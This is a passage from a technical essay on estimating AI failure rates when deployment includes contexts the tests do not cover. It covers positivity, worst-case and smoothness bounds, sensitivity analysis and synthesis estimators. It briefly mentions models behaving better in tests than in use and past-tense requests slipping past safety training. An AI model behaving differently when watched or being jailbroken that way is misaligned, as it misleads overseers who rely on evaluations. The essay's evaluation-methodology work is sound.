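Whether positivity fails depends on which features the evaluator records. Suppose the assistant's developer doesn't record tool use and counts long tasks with tools as coding. The merged context makes up 30% of both deployment and the tests, so its transport weight is 1. Test coverage rises from 95% to 100%, and positivity holds. But the estimated failure rate is still 1.8%, and the true rate is still 2.7%. In the merged context, the assistant fails 2% of the time in tests but 5% of the time in deployment, because a sixth of the deployed interactions are long tasks with tools. The 0.9-point error now comes from a failure of exchangeability, which the evaluator can't detect from the data.

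Recording the feature reveals the gap but doesn't fill it. Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, gives the example of an experiment with cash grants in northern Uganda, where every participant had completed an application and passed a screening. Researchers who wanted to apply the result to the whole region could have measured everyone's motivation, but they would still have had no data on how unmotivated people respond to a grant. Huang also treats dropout from an experiment as a gap of this kind. The equivalent in AI evaluation would be discarding every test that hits a time limit, which could leave a context with no graded tests even though the developer had attempted some.

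Recording many features, on the other hand, spreads the tests too thinly. Collecting more data helps with a few simple features, but Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) note in *Positivity* that larger samples cannot fill every gap if even one feature is continuous, such as exact age. The evaluator then has to rely on a model again by assuming that nearby values give similar results.

In *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) study strict overlap, which in this setting would put a fixed upper limit on the transport weight. They show that under this limit, the average difference between the two populations' feature means has to shrink towards zero as the number of features grows, unless the features are strongly correlated. A deliberately lopsided test set is unlikely to meet that condition. A single feature can also violate strict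 overlap. If the logarithm of conversation length follows a bell curve in both populations, with the same spread but a higher average in deployment, the transport weight increases without limit as conversations get longer.

Text is an extreme case because a prompt has so many features. Test prompts may have tidier grammar, a standard layout or an invented company name that recurs across hundreds of items. A selection model that uses the full text could then identify nearly every test prompt. Almost all of deployment would appear untested, even though most of those details may have no effect on whether the AI model fails.

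Gui and Veitch (2022) address a related problem in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*. They want to estimate how a polite tone affects the time people take to answer an email. Adjusting for the whole text is impossible, since the text determines whether the email is polite. They therefore train a language model to predict the response time for a polite and a rude version of each email, and adjust only for those two predictions. This discards wording that reveals the tone but doesn't otherwise affect the response time. An evaluator could similarly reduce each prompt to its predicted failure rate and compare how often each rate occurs in tests and deployment.

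The adaptation has a weakness that the original lacks, because a safety evaluator has graded outcomes only from tests, whereas Gui and Veitch have outcomes for both polite and rude emails. If no test used tools, the outcome model cannot capture their effect, and the reduced description will omit them. Long tasks with tools would then look like ordinary coding, as they did in the merged context. This approach is good for removing irrelevant differences in style, but someone who understands the AI system has to decide which untested features to keep.

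### Diagnostics

The most direct check is to train a classifier to distinguish tests from logs. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if every interaction in the pool has between a 10% and a 90% chance of coming from the tests, no classifier can be right more than 90% of the time. An accuracy of 99% would therefore show that some interactions fall outside those limits. This is a problem when deployment contexts are missing from the tests, but not when the tests include situations that never arise in deployment, because those have a transport weight of zero. Ung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Identification strategies for combining an experimental study with external data*, observe that when researchers transport trial results, the common mismatch is that the trial lacks part of the target population, because eligibility rules exclude some of the patients a treatment is meant for.

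Low accuracy doesn't rule out an untested context either. In a pool of 1,000 tests and 1,000 logs from the four-context example, the best possible classifier labels 72.5% correctly. If long tasks with tools are counted as coding, the best possible accuracy falls to 70%, so a gap covering a twentieth of deployment changes accuracy by only 2.5 points.

It is more useful to compare the share of logs that the classifier labels as deployment with the share of tests it labels that way. If it labels 40% of the logs and only 1% of the tests as deployment, the average transport weight among those interactions is 40, so at least one context has a weight of 40 or more. The evaluator should then read a sample of those logs, because the two shares alone don't show whether the logs contain a new kind of task or just have an unusual layout.

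Another common check is to look for extreme weights. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, a simulation study of methods for medical data, recommends this and also checking whether the average weight is far from 1. Evaluators can summarise the spread of the weights as an effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted tests that would give the same precision. In the four-context example, the largest weight is 3 and the 1,000 tests have an effective sample size of 445.

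Both diagnostics can mislead because they use only tested contexts. If the developer replaces one medical test with a test of a long task with tools, the new test's weight of 50 cuts the effective sample size from 445 to 221. The developer now has slightly more information, but both diagnostics look much worse. An evaluator who tried to maximise the effective sample size would delete the only test of long tasks with tools.

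The average weight does reveal the gap. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected average weight and the unsupported share add up to 1. In the example, the weights average 0.95, which matches the 5% of deployment without tests. This works only if the weights are accurate and the evaluator hasn't rescaled them. Dividing the weights by their average or using entropy balancing makes their average 1, whatever the size of the gap. *Covariate association eliminating weights* warns that methods that balance features exactly tend to give estimates with a small variance, which can hide that the estimate relies almost entirely on extrapolation.

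The selection model can conceal a gap too. Zivich and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no features, in which everyone with one combination of features received the treatment. A logistic regression cannot predict a probability of exactly zero, and one that treats the two features separately estimates the probability of going untreated in that group from neighbouring combinations. A random forest gave similar estimates when each of its final groups had to contain at least ten people. When the minimum was five, it predicted a probability of zero, which caused a division by zero. A table counting the tests and logs for each combination of important features is therefore a good check on any fitted model.

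### Dropping the feature or shrinking the target

A developer who cannot run new tests can restore positivity in two common ways. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transportability without positivity*, illustrate both with a trial of two ways to offer tests for sexually transmitted infections. They kept only the trial's male participants and tried to estimate the result for a simulated clinic that also treats women. In this example, the researcher can either stop adjusting for gender, so that the men's results stand in for the women's, or report a result for the clinic's male patients only.

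Dropping a feature keeps the original question but requires exchangeability to hold without that feature. For the assistant, this means assuming that long tasks with tools fail as often as the coding tasks that now share their context. Dropping a feature such as a prompt's layout is reasonable if the layout affects whether the prompt looks like a test but not whether the AI model fails. It is hard to defend when the evaluator included the feature because it seemed likely to affect failures. Zivich and colleagues make this objection to dropping gender.

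Restricting the target avoids any assumption about the untested context. The developer reports a failure rate of 1.79% for the 95% of use that excludes long tasks with tools. This is correct, but the original question was about all use. A reader who takes 1.79% as the rate for all use is assuming that the missing 5% has the same failure rate as the rest. Someone still has to decide whether to release the assistant with tools, just as the clinic still has to decide what to offer women. A developer who wants to describe all use without guessing can instead report bounds on the overall failure rate.

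Researchers often restrict the target by trimming, which means dropping every interaction whose estimated chance of being in the tests is outside some limits. With many features, this can remove most of the data. D'Amour and colleagues show that if the best classifier can tell with 99% accuracy whether an interaction came from the tests, at most 10% of the pool can have a chance between 10% and 90%. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025) point out in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* that the remaining group can also be hard to describe. A product manager can act on "all use except long tasks with tools", but not on "all interactions with a fitted probability above 0.1".

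*Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap* (Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2026) shows that trimming also eliminates double robustness, although it reduces variance. If the evaluator drops tests with large weights but still estimates the rate for all of deployment, those tests no longer correct the outcome model, even when their weights were right. Ma and colleagues add a bias correction that restores double robustness without changing the rate being estimated. Their method is for weak overlap, where data are thin, and a context with no tests has no data from which to estimate a correction.

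*Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* (Petersen, Porter and colleagues, 2010) describes all such restrictions as giving up some closeness to the original question to get a question that the data can answer. AI developers can also change the deployment population to match the restricted target, which medical researchers usually cannot do. If the assistant launches without tools, deployment no longer includes long tasks with tools, so the developer does not need to guess their failure rate. However, the shares of the other contexts may change. Users who cannot connect their files might paste them into the chat instead, and the developer would need new logs to find out how often this happens.

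## Bounds and sensitivity analysis for untested contexts

Guessing a failure rate for long tasks with tools, the untested 5% of use, gives a single figure for all use, but that figure may be badly wrong. An evaluator can instead report a range containing every deployed failure rate consistent with the test results and their assumptions about the untested tasks. With the weakest assumptions, the range is too wide for most safety decisions. Stronger assumptions narrow it, but the evaluator has to defend them.

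### Worst-case bounds

Long tasks with tools can't fail less than 0% or more than 100% of the time. Write ψ₁ for the tested contexts' contribution to the deployed rate, u for the untested share of deployment and r for the unknown failure rate in that share. Then

ψ = ψ₁ + u × r, so ψ₁ ≤ ψ ≤ ψ₁ + u.

For the assistant, ψ₁ is 1.7 points and u is 5%. The deployed failure rate is therefore between 1.7%, if long tasks with tools never fail, and 6.7%, if they always fail. The width of this range equals the untested share, whatever the test results are.

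These ranges are often called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski, who published them for treatment effects in 1990. Manski's version also dropped exchangeability, and Susmann and colleagues point out that its range always includes a treatment effect of zero. For an AI model, dropping exchangeability would make the range 0% to 100%, because nobody has graded the deployed interactions. Susmann and colleagues therefore assume exchangeability where there are data and use the worst case only where there are none. Their range can still miss the true rate if a model behaves better in tests than in use.

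The evaluator can estimate the two ends by running the doubly robust estimator twice, replacing the outcome model's predictions for untested contexts with 0% and then with 100%. With 1,000 tests and 1,000 logs, adding 95% margins for sampling error widens the range to 0.8% to 8.3%. The upper end has a larger margin because it includes the 5% share, which is estimated from only 1,000 logs. With a million logs, the upper end would fall to 7.6%. More tests would shrink the margins until only the range from 1.7% to 6.7% was left, which would still contain the true rate, unlike the narrow intervals that came from guessing a rate of 2% for the untested tasks.

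When failures are rare, even a small gap in testing can put the upper bound far above the measured rate. The assistant's untested 5% could contribute almost three times as many failures as all its tested contexts combined. The problem is worse for rarer failures. OpenAI forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol. If tests showed that rate but left out one deployed turn in a thousand, the upper bound would be about 109 per 100,000, nearly 13 times as high. Tests would have to cover more than 99.99% of deployed turns to keep the bound below twice the measured rate.

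The lower bound is more useful. Ignoring sampling error, an assistant that must fail less than 1.5% of the time has missed its target, however well it handles long tasks with tools. Showing that it meets a target is much harder, because its failure rate could be as high as 6.7% in the worst case, and the target would have to be above that.

### Contexts with very few tests

A context with one or two tests is almost as difficult to handle as one with none, because each of those tests has a very large transport weight. Susmann and colleagues set a threshold for how likely each treatment must be for a given kind of person, and apply the worst case to anyone below it. A treatment effect requires data on both treated and untreated people, so either group can be too small. A failure rate requires only tests, and having too many tests of a context does no harm. An evaluator can therefore adapt the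 method by setting a maximum transport weight, k:

ψ₁(k) ≤ ψ ≤ ψ₁(k) + u(k).

Here ψ₁(k) is the contribution of contexts with weights up to k, and u(k) is the share of deployment in contexts with larger weights or no tests.

A low k widens the range by counting more of deployment as untested, while a high k lets a few heavily weighted tests increase the sampling error. Suppose long tasks with tools make up 5% of deployment and fail 20% of the time. If 10 of the developer's 1,000 tests cover these tasks, each has a weight of 5, and the 95% interval for the deployed failure rate is about 3.1 points wide. With only one such test, the weight is 50 and the interval is about 8.1 points wide. Ignoring that test and allowing the tasks' failure rate to be anywhere from 0% to 100% gives a range about 6.9 points wide, with 5 points from the untested tasks and 1.9 from sampling error in the other contexts.

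These widths are only rough with so few tests. If two of the ten long tasks failed, the exact binomial 95% interval for their failure rate would run from about 3% to 56%, so long tasks would contribute between 0.1 and 2.8 points to the deployed rate.

A sharp cut-off makes estimation difficult because a tiny error in the selection model can move a context across it. Susmann and colleagues replace it with a gradual cut-off that counts at least as much of the population as untested, which makes the bounds slightly wider but keeps them valid. Their estimator resembles the ordinary doubly robust one, but it also uses the selection model to decide which contexts count as untested, so a good outcome model can't fully make up for a bad selection model. The theorem behind their confidence intervals requires the errors in both models to shrink faster than n^(−1/4).

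An evaluator who tried many cut-offs and reported the narrowest interval would normally overstate their confidence. Susmann and colleagues solve this by widening every interval enough for the narrowest one to remain valid. They calculate how much to widen the intervals with a bootstrap, which simulates sampling error by randomly reweighting the data. When they tried 162 combinations of cut-off and smoothing, the margins increased by only about 10%.

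The method was tested on simulated data with a true treatment effect of 0.227, on a scale from −1 to 1. For a tenth of the simulated people, one of the two treatments had a probability below 2%. The table gives results averaged over 5,000 data sets of 1,000 observations each.

| Simulated data | Method | Mean width | Median width | Interval coverage | Runs that detected an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
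| Poor overlap | Bounds | 0.21 | 0.21 | 99.8% | 100% |
| Poor overlap | Doubly robust | 0.90 | 0.19 | 95.9% | 57% |
| Poor overlap, only data sets with a weight above 100 | Bounds | 0.20 | 0.20 | 99.4% | 100% |
| Poor overlap, only data sets with a weight above 100 | Doubly robust | 1.35 | 2.00 | 98.8% | 31% |
| Good overlap | Bounds | 0.13 | 0.13 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Good overlap | Doubly robust | 0.13 | 0.13 | 95.0% | 100% |

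The ordinary estimator usually did well, but a single extreme weight could make its interval cover every possible effect. The bounds avoided this with little downside when there were 1,000 observations. With only 100, the bounds detected the effect in 34% of the runs with poor overlap, compared with 51% for the ordinary estimator.

Susmann and colleagues also re-analysed six real data sets. In three of them, the doubly robust interval ran from −1 to 1, while the intervals from the bounds were between 0.02 and 0.08 wide. One of the three covered 5,735 patients, some of whom had a catheter placed in the right side of the heart. The bounds put the procedure's effect on 30-day survival between −10 and −3 percentage points. Another came from an experiment that randomly assigned pupils to classes of different sizes, so its apparent gaps probably came from the fitted selection model rather than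 real differences between the groups. The methods gave similar widths in two of the other data sets. In the last, which recorded American legislators' replies to emails, the bounds gave a wider interval than the doubly robust method (0.74 against 0.64).

These results are less encouraging for safety than for medicine. The bounds can show that a treatment has some effect whenever the effect is larger than the share of people without comparable data, but an AI developer usually needs to show that a small failure rate is below a slightly larger limit. Even the narrowest of the six intervals was 2 points wide, which is more than the assistant's measured failure rate.

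### Assuming a maximum failure rate

An evaluator who thinks a 100% failure rate is unrealistic can assume a smaller maximum. Susmann and colleagues extend their bounds this way, replacing 0 and 1 with any lower and upper limits on the average outcome in the group without data. If long tasks with tools fail at most 30% of the time, the deployed rate is between 1.7% and 3.2%. The evaluator then has to justify the 30%, perhaps with outside knowledge such as a simulation of the missing tasks.

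An automatic grader could provide some evidence, because the developer has ungraded logs of these tasks. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows how imperfect measurements from pretrained models can tighten bounds on an average when some outcomes are missing. In a partly simulated customer-service experiment, simple language-model measurements made the bounds about 89% narrower on average. But to adapt this method to an untested context, an evaluator would have to assume that the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes there as in the tested contexts. For example, a grader that reliably recognises bad medical advice may still miss a deleted file in a log with hundreds of steps.

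### Limiting how fast the failure rate can change

A maximum can also come from similar contexts that do have tests. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, develop this idea for the problem that Sachdeva and colleagues studied, using data from an old rule for choosing actions to evaluate a new one. They split the new rule's average result into a part with data and a part without, then estimate the first in the usual way, which can be doubly robust, and bound the second.

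For those bounds, they assume that the average outcome can change by at most L for each unit of distance between contexts, a property known as Lipschitz smoothness. If d(x, x′) is the distance between an untested context x and a tested context x′, then

μ(x′) − L × d(x, x′) ≤ μ(x) ≤ μ(x′) + L × d(x, x′).

Each tested context gives one such pair of limits. The evaluator takes the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit, and cuts them off at 0% and 100%.

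Suppose that coding, which has a failure rate of 2%, is the closest tested context to long tasks with tools, at a distance of 0.3, and that the other tested contexts are far enough away to give looser limits. If the failure rate can change by at most 40 points per unit of distance, long tasks with tools fail at most 2 + 40 × 0.3 = 14% of the time. They contribute at most 0.7 points to the deployed failure rate, which is therefore between 1.7% and 2.4%. The table shows how this range depends on L.

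| Largest change per unit of distance (L) | Highest rate for long tasks with tools | Range for the deployed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 4.4% | 1.7% to 1.9% |
| 40 points | 14% | 1.7% to 2.4% |
| 60 points | 20% | 1.7% to 2.7% |
| 80 points | 26% | 1.7% to 3.0% |
| No limit | 100% | 1.7% to 6.7% |

If these tasks fail 20% of the time, the true deployed failure rate is 2.7%, which is outside the ranges in the first two rows.

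Khan and colleagues prove that the rate in each untested context can be bounded separately, even though the limit on change also applies between untested contexts. Suppose long tasks with tools in another language are also untested and are 0.2 away from those in English. With L at 40, going from coding through the English tasks gives an upper limit of 2 + 12 + 8 = 22%. The direct distance from coding is at most 0.5, so the direct limit is also at most 22%. An indirect route can never give a tighter limit than a direct one, so the evaluator only needs the distances from untested to tested contexts.

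The bounds become much harder to estimate as the number of features grows, because they depend on the failure rate in particular tested contexts rather than on an average over many. With ten features, Khan and colleagues' result implies that the mean squared error can fall no faster than n^(−1/6) in general. At that rate, halving the error would take 64 times as much data. The slow rate also rules out standard confidence intervals, and Khan and colleagues leave constructing valid ones to future work.

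The same framework can use an assumption about which uses fail more often. For example, an evaluator might be confident that long tasks with tools fail at least as often as ordinary coding. Assuming this raises the lower bound on the failure rate from 1.7% to 1.8% but leaves the upper bound at 6.7%. Such assumptions tend to be plausible when the untested uses are longer or more complicated than the tested ones, but they raise only the lower bound, so they cannot show that a model is safe.

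### Two tests of the smoothness bounds

Khan and colleagues first tried the bounds on 1,299 records from a standard yeast data set, each with eight features and one of four labels. The rule they evaluated chose a label at random, using probabilities from a logistic regression. The rule that generated the data was the same, except that it never chose a label whose probability was below 5%. Since they knew the correct labels, they could check whether each range contained the true accuracy, allowing an error of up to 0.01.

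With L set to 5, the range contained the true accuracy in 71% of runs with 1,000 observations and 98% with 10,000. The worst-case range did so in 75% and 99%. The worst-case assumption was true by construction, so that range's misses with 1,000 observations came from sampling error, which the ranges didn't allow for. With L set to 2, the range contained the true accuracy in 86% of runs with 5,000 observations but under 10% with 10,000. With the larger sample, the fitted outcome model usually changed faster than L allowed, so no range existed. A missing range is a useful warning that L is too small, but it is based only on contexts with data and can't reveal a sudden change outside them.

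Their other test is closer to estimating rare failures, because most people who see a news article don't click on it. It used 16,628 visits to Yahoo's front page, which had shown articles at random. Khan and colleagues kept the 10,086 visits that fitted a selective rule, under which users who seemed unlikely to click saw only promising articles. They then estimated the click rates of less selective rules, for which 4.3% to 16.8% of the data points had no counterpart in the kept data.

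The outcome model alone overestimated click rates, which corresponds to underestimating failures if a click counts as a success. With L set to 1, the bounds were 74% to 92% narrower than the worst-case bounds. For larger values of L, they consistently overlapped the 95% confidence intervals from the random data. This is encouraging, although two ranges can overlap even when one misses the true value.

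### Choosing the distance and the limit

The tested contexts give only a minimum for L. If medical advice is 0.5 away from coding and fails 4 points more often, L must be at least 8 points per unit of distance. Khan and colleagues warn that the outcome may be much less smooth where there are no data, so any value above the minimum is a subjective judgement. A developer has an interest in choosing a low value, and could present 8 as an estimate from data and report a deployed rate of at most 1.9%.

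They recommend working backwards from the decision. If the highest acceptable failure rate is 3%, the table shows that the assistant passes as long as L is no more than 80. The developer and its critics can then argue about whether the failure rate could rise faster than that between coding and long tasks with tools. The developer should choose how to measure distance before seeing the results, because halving every distance has the same effect on the bound as halving L.

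The distance is harder to choose for text than for a few numerical features. With many features, most contexts are far from each other, and the bounds become nearly as wide as the worst-case bounds. A measure based on similarity of wording can instead place prompts too close together. It could put a past-tense request that gets past a model's safety training very close to the present-tense version that the model refuses, and L would have to be very large to allow for the difference in the model's responses.

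Tools can cause a similar jump. An assistant without file access can't delete a file by mistake, so the rate of that failure is zero until the developer gives it access. Khan and colleagues note that categorical features may satisfy the smoothness assumption only with a large L, and tool access is categorical. Smoothness is easier to defend for gradual changes, such as from ten-step to twelve-step tasks, unless something abrupt happens in between, like the model running out of space for earlier instructions.

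### How bad an untested context would have to be

Huang also works backwards, by asking how large a gap and how unusual an untested group would be enough to overturn a conclusion. Let V = 1 for deployed interactions in untested contexts and V = 0 for the rest. If the evaluator uses the tested contexts' failure rate for all deployment, the error is

bias = E[F | V = 0] − E[F] = u × (E[F | V = 0] − E[F | V = 1]),

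where all the averages are over deployment. For the assistant, this is 0.05 × (1.79% − 20%) = −0.91 points.

Huang's original formula is for treatment effects, but the same algebra works for failures. The difference between the two groups' failure rates equals the covariance of F and V divided by the variance of V, which is u(1 − u). Let R² be the squared correlation between F and V, or the share of the variation in failures that V explains. Then

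|bias| = √[R² × var(F) × u / (1 − u)].

The variance of F includes the untested contexts, so the evaluator can't measure it. Huang expresses it through the variance in the tested part, σ², and the ratio C of the variance within the untested part to σ²:

|bias| = √[R² / (1 − R²) × (1 + C × u / (1 − u)) × u × σ²].

The formula gives the size of the error but not its direction.

Huang summarizes this in one number, the overlap robustness value. If C = 1 and u and R² are equal, it is their shared value at which the bias would be just large enough to move the estimate to a chosen threshold. If a is the distance from the estimate to that threshold divided by σ, the robustness value is a / (1 + a). A value near 1 means that only a huge and very unusual gap would change the conclusion.

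Huang estimated that the cash grants in northern Uganda would increase vocational training by 207 hours and cash earnings by 7,220 shillings across the region. The robustness values for reducing these effects to zero were 0.37 for training and 0.18 for earnings. For the training effect to fall to zero, 37% of the region's population would have to be missing from the experiment, and whether a person was missing or included would have to explain 37% of the variation in the grant's effect. The earnings estimate was already weak, with a standard error of 7,140 shillings, almost as large as the estimate.

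The value of 0.37 is less reassuring than it sounds because about 54% of the region's population was outside the experiment's age range of 14 to 59. With a gap that large, the formula implies that the division would have to explain only about 23% of the variation to eliminate the effect on training. Huang also calculated the bias from gaps that resembled groups in the data. A gap like the under-18s would bias the training estimate by 193 hours, nearly the whole estimate, and one like people with less than nine years of education would bias it by 547 hours. For earnings, a gap like the under-18s would produce a bias more than five times the estimate. Neither the training estimate nor the earnings estimate therefore seems safe to apply to the whole region.

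R² is a poor scale for rare failures. If long tasks with tools fail 20% of the time, they fail about eleven times as often as the assistant's other tasks, but R² is only about 6%. Setting C = 1 is also misleading, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends on its rate. In this example C is about 9, and setting it to 1 would reduce the calculated bias from 0.91 to 0.77 points.

When the evaluator knows the untested share, it is simpler to calculate the failure rate r* at which the untested contexts would push the deployed rate to a safety threshold t:

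r* = (t − ψ₁) / u.

For the assistant, with a threshold of 3%, r* is (3 − 1.7) / 0.05 = 26%. The table shows other cases, all with an average failure rate of 1.79% in the tested contexts.

| Untested share of deployment | Threshold of 2% | Threshold of 3% | Threshold of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | cannot be reached | cannot be reached |
| 5% | 6% | 26% | 66% |
| 10% | 4% | 14% | 34% |
| 20% | 3% | 8% | 18% |

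These figures ignore sampling error. With 1,000 tests, the one-sided 95% upper limit for the tested contexts' contribution is about 2.5 points. Using that limit instead of 1.7 points reduces r* for the assistant from 26% to about 10%. More tests of chat, coding and medical advice would therefore strengthen the safety case, even though they provide no information about long tasks with tools.

Huang's comparison with known groups can help judge whether 26% is plausible. Medical advice, the worst tested context, fails 4.6 times as often as chat and coding combined. If long tasks with tools failed 4.6 times as often as the tested average, they would fail about 8% of the time, and the deployed rate would be 2.1%. For the deployed rate to reach the 3% threshold, they would have to fail 14.5 times as often as the tested average, which is about three times the factor for medical advice.

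This comparison depends on testing a varied set of contexts. Huang observes that experiments on very similar people can appear more robust, although they cover less of the population. The same could happen with AI tests. If the failure rate in the tested contexts were only 0.1%, the robustness value for a 3% threshold would be about 0.48, compared with 0.08 for the assistant. A developer could get that result by testing only the easy contexts.

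## Experiments that hide a group and then predict it

An evaluator who estimates a failure rate for an untested context can't check the estimate directly, but can find out how well similar estimates have worked. To do this, the evaluator hides the known outcomes of one group, predicts them from the remaining data and compares the prediction with the actual outcomes. Ordinary cross-validation is a weaker check because it removes tests at random, which usually leaves some tests in every context.

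The assistant's developer could try this with its existing 1,000 tests. The simplest outcome model assumes that the assistant fails as often in a hidden context as it does on average in the remaining tests.

| Hidden context | Predicted failure rate | Actual failure rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 4.5% | 1% | +3.5 points |
| Coding | 4.6% | 2% | +2.6 points |
| Medical advice | 1.6% | 6% | −4.4 points |

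An error of 4 points in a context that makes up 5% of use would change the deployed failure rate by only 0.2 points. But if long tasks with tools fail 20% of the time, the same method would predict 3.8% for them and be wrong by about 16 points. These experiments can also make extrapolation look easier than it is, because they only hide contexts that the developer was able to test.

### A trial with its women removed

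Zivich and colleagues ran such an experiment with the trial they used to illustrate restricting the target and dropping a feature. The trial's organisers texted 2,063 people an offer of either a self-sampling kit for sexually transmitted infections, which they could order online, or ordinary walk-in testing. They recorded who took a test within six weeks. Zivich and colleagues kept only the 1,016 men. Among the men with a recorded outcome, 53% of those offered a kit took a test, compared with 21% of those offered walk-in testing. The target was a simulated clinic with 1,000 patients, 57% of them women. Because the original trial included women, Zivich and colleagues could check their predictions against the full data.

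Both restrictions overstated the benefit of offering kits at the clinic, because the kits made less difference to women. Their estimates were similar because the clinic's men and women had the same age distribution.

In a simulation based on the trial, two thirds of the clinic's patients were women, and offering kits raised the share of patients who took a test by 21.7 percentage points. With 1,000 men in the trial, the estimate under either restriction was about 10.6 points too high, and its 95% interval contained the true value in only 4% of runs. With 500 men, the interval was wider and contained the true value in 28% of runs, so collecting more data from the wrong group increased confidence in a wrong estimate, as it did with the assistant.

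### Adding a model for the missing group

Zivich and colleagues propose a "synthesis estimator", which combines a statistical model of the people in the trial with a model of the missing group based on outside information. In their example, the log-odds that a patient takes a test are

α₀ + α₁A + α₂V + α₃V² + β₀W + β₁AW,

where A is 1 if the message offers a kit, V is the patient's age and W is 1 for women. A logistic regression on the men's results estimates the α terms. The β terms describe how women differ from men, so the men's results can't provide them. The researcher has to get them from other studies or experts, and expresses them as a range of plausible values.

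A Monte Carlo procedure, which uses repeated random draws, includes this uncertainty in the result. The researcher draws α values consistent with the men's data and β values from the plausible range, resamples the clinic's patients, and calculates the effect. Zivich and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times for the real trial. The middle 95% of the results form an interval that reflects both sampling error and uncertainty about women. They caution that this is not a standard confidence interval, because it depends partly on the researcher's judgement.

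With accurate β values, the estimate for the clinic was almost identical to the one from the full trial, though less precise. The estimate overstated the effect when the signs were reversed. The accurate values came from the full trial, including the hidden women, so the result confirms that the method uses good information correctly, but doesn't show that researchers could have found such information elsewhere.

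The simulation measured how much the outside information matters. These results are for the version based on an outcome model, with 1,000 men in the trial:

| Assumption about women | Average error | Average interval width | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target restricted to men | +10.6 points | 11.2 points | 4% |
| Gender dropped | +10.6 points | 11.2 points | 4% |
| Probably similar to men, but very uncertain | +7.8 points | 43.0 points | 100% |
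| Accurate outside information | −0.2 points | 16.8 points | 98% |
| Outside information with signs reversed | +20.5 points | 16.3 points | 0% |

The wrong information gave an interval about as narrow as the accurate information did, so you can't tell from an interval's width whether its outside information is right. The very uncertain assumption was also off-centre, but its interval was always wide enough to contain the true value.

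The accurate information in the simulation came from a second trial with 2,000 people from the clinic's own population. Anyone with such a trial could have used it to answer the question directly. It's more encouraging that the method worked about as well when the second trial's participants were older than the clinic's patients. In that case, its intervals contained the true value 97% of the time.

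Outside information also has to match the model. The β terms above compare men and women of the same age, but published studies often report averages over all ages. Zivich and colleagues provide a weighting version that can use those averages, though its interval is somewhat wider (20.1 points instead of 16.8). AI evaluators would often face the same mismatch, because a published failure rate is usually an average over a benchmark with its own mix of topics and task lengths.

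### No difference is also an assumption

Zivich and colleagues argue that restricting the target and dropping gender are both special cases of their method, in which the model of people outside the trial always contributes zero. Anyone who applies the men's result to the whole clinic assumes, with no uncertainty, that women respond like men. A range of β values centred on zero is a weaker assumption, though it takes more work to use. The argument doesn't apply to a researcher who reports a result for men and leaves the question about women open.

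The method is simpler for an AI system because the evaluator wants one failure rate, not the difference between two treatments. Suppose outside information suggests that the odds of failure are 10 times as high for long tasks with tools as for coding, with a plausible range of 2.5 to 40 times. The failure rate for coding is 2%, which implies a rate of about 17% for long tasks with tools, with a range of 5% to 45%. The deployed failure rate would then be about 2.5%, with a range of 1.9% to 3.9% before allowing for sampling error. That range contains the true rate of 2.7% and is much narrower than the worst-case range of 1.7% to 6.7%. But a developer who believed the odds were only 1 to 2.25 times as high as for coding would report a range of 1.8% to 1.9% and miss the true rate.

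### Gaps along a continuous feature

Gender had two categories in this trial, but many gaps in AI tests lie along a scale, as when tasks take more steps than the test software allows. *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to this case. For example, an HIV trial might exclude patients with a count above some limit for CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, although doctors want to treat them too.

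The paper proposes two augmented weighting estimators, similar to the ordinary doubly robust one. Below the limit, the researcher fits an outcome regression to the trial data using the transport weights. Above it, the researcher adds an adjustment from outside information. The first estimator models the average outcome under each treatment, and the second models how the treatment's effect changes with the feature. An AI evaluator would need the first, since a failure rate doesn't compare treatments.

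Suppose the assistant's tests cover tasks of up to 20 steps, and the failure rate rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, from 0.1% at one step to 2% at 20. If the trend continues, 60-step tasks will fail 6% of the time. If outside information suggests that each step beyond the twentieth could add up to 0.3 points more than the trend, the rate could be as high as 18%. Extending the fitted line without adjustment assumes that this extra increase is zero.

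The proof that the estimator for average outcomes converges to the truth requires the adjustment outside the tested range to be correct. Double robustness therefore protects the estimate only within that range.

### Predicting AI performance on new kinds of task

Whether outcome models for AI extrapolate depends on how different the new tasks are. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by withholding first individual questions, then whole tasks and finally whole benchmarks. They used 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and predicted whether each of 15 language models would answer correctly.

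They compared three kinds of predictor. The first was a random forest that used ratings of what each question demands, such as logical reasoning or specialist knowledge. A language model assigned these ratings using written scales. The second was also a random forest, but it used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meanings of the question's words. The third was a language model fine-tuned on the questions' text.

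The table gives the AUROC for each, with calibration error in brackets. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. The averages across the 15 models give more weight to the more accurate ones.

| Predictor | New questions | New tasks | New benchmarks |
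|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 0.84 (1.1 points) | 0.81 (2.2 points) | 0.75 (3.7 points) |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 (3.2 points) | 0.74 (4.7 points) | 0.48 (11.4 points) |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 (4.3 points) | 0.79 (7.5 points) | 0.69 (12.1 points) |

All three predictors did well on new questions from familiar tasks, but this poorly predicted their performance on new benchmarks. For GPT-4o, the embedding method's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. An evaluator who tested that outcome model only on random held-out questions would have missed the drop.

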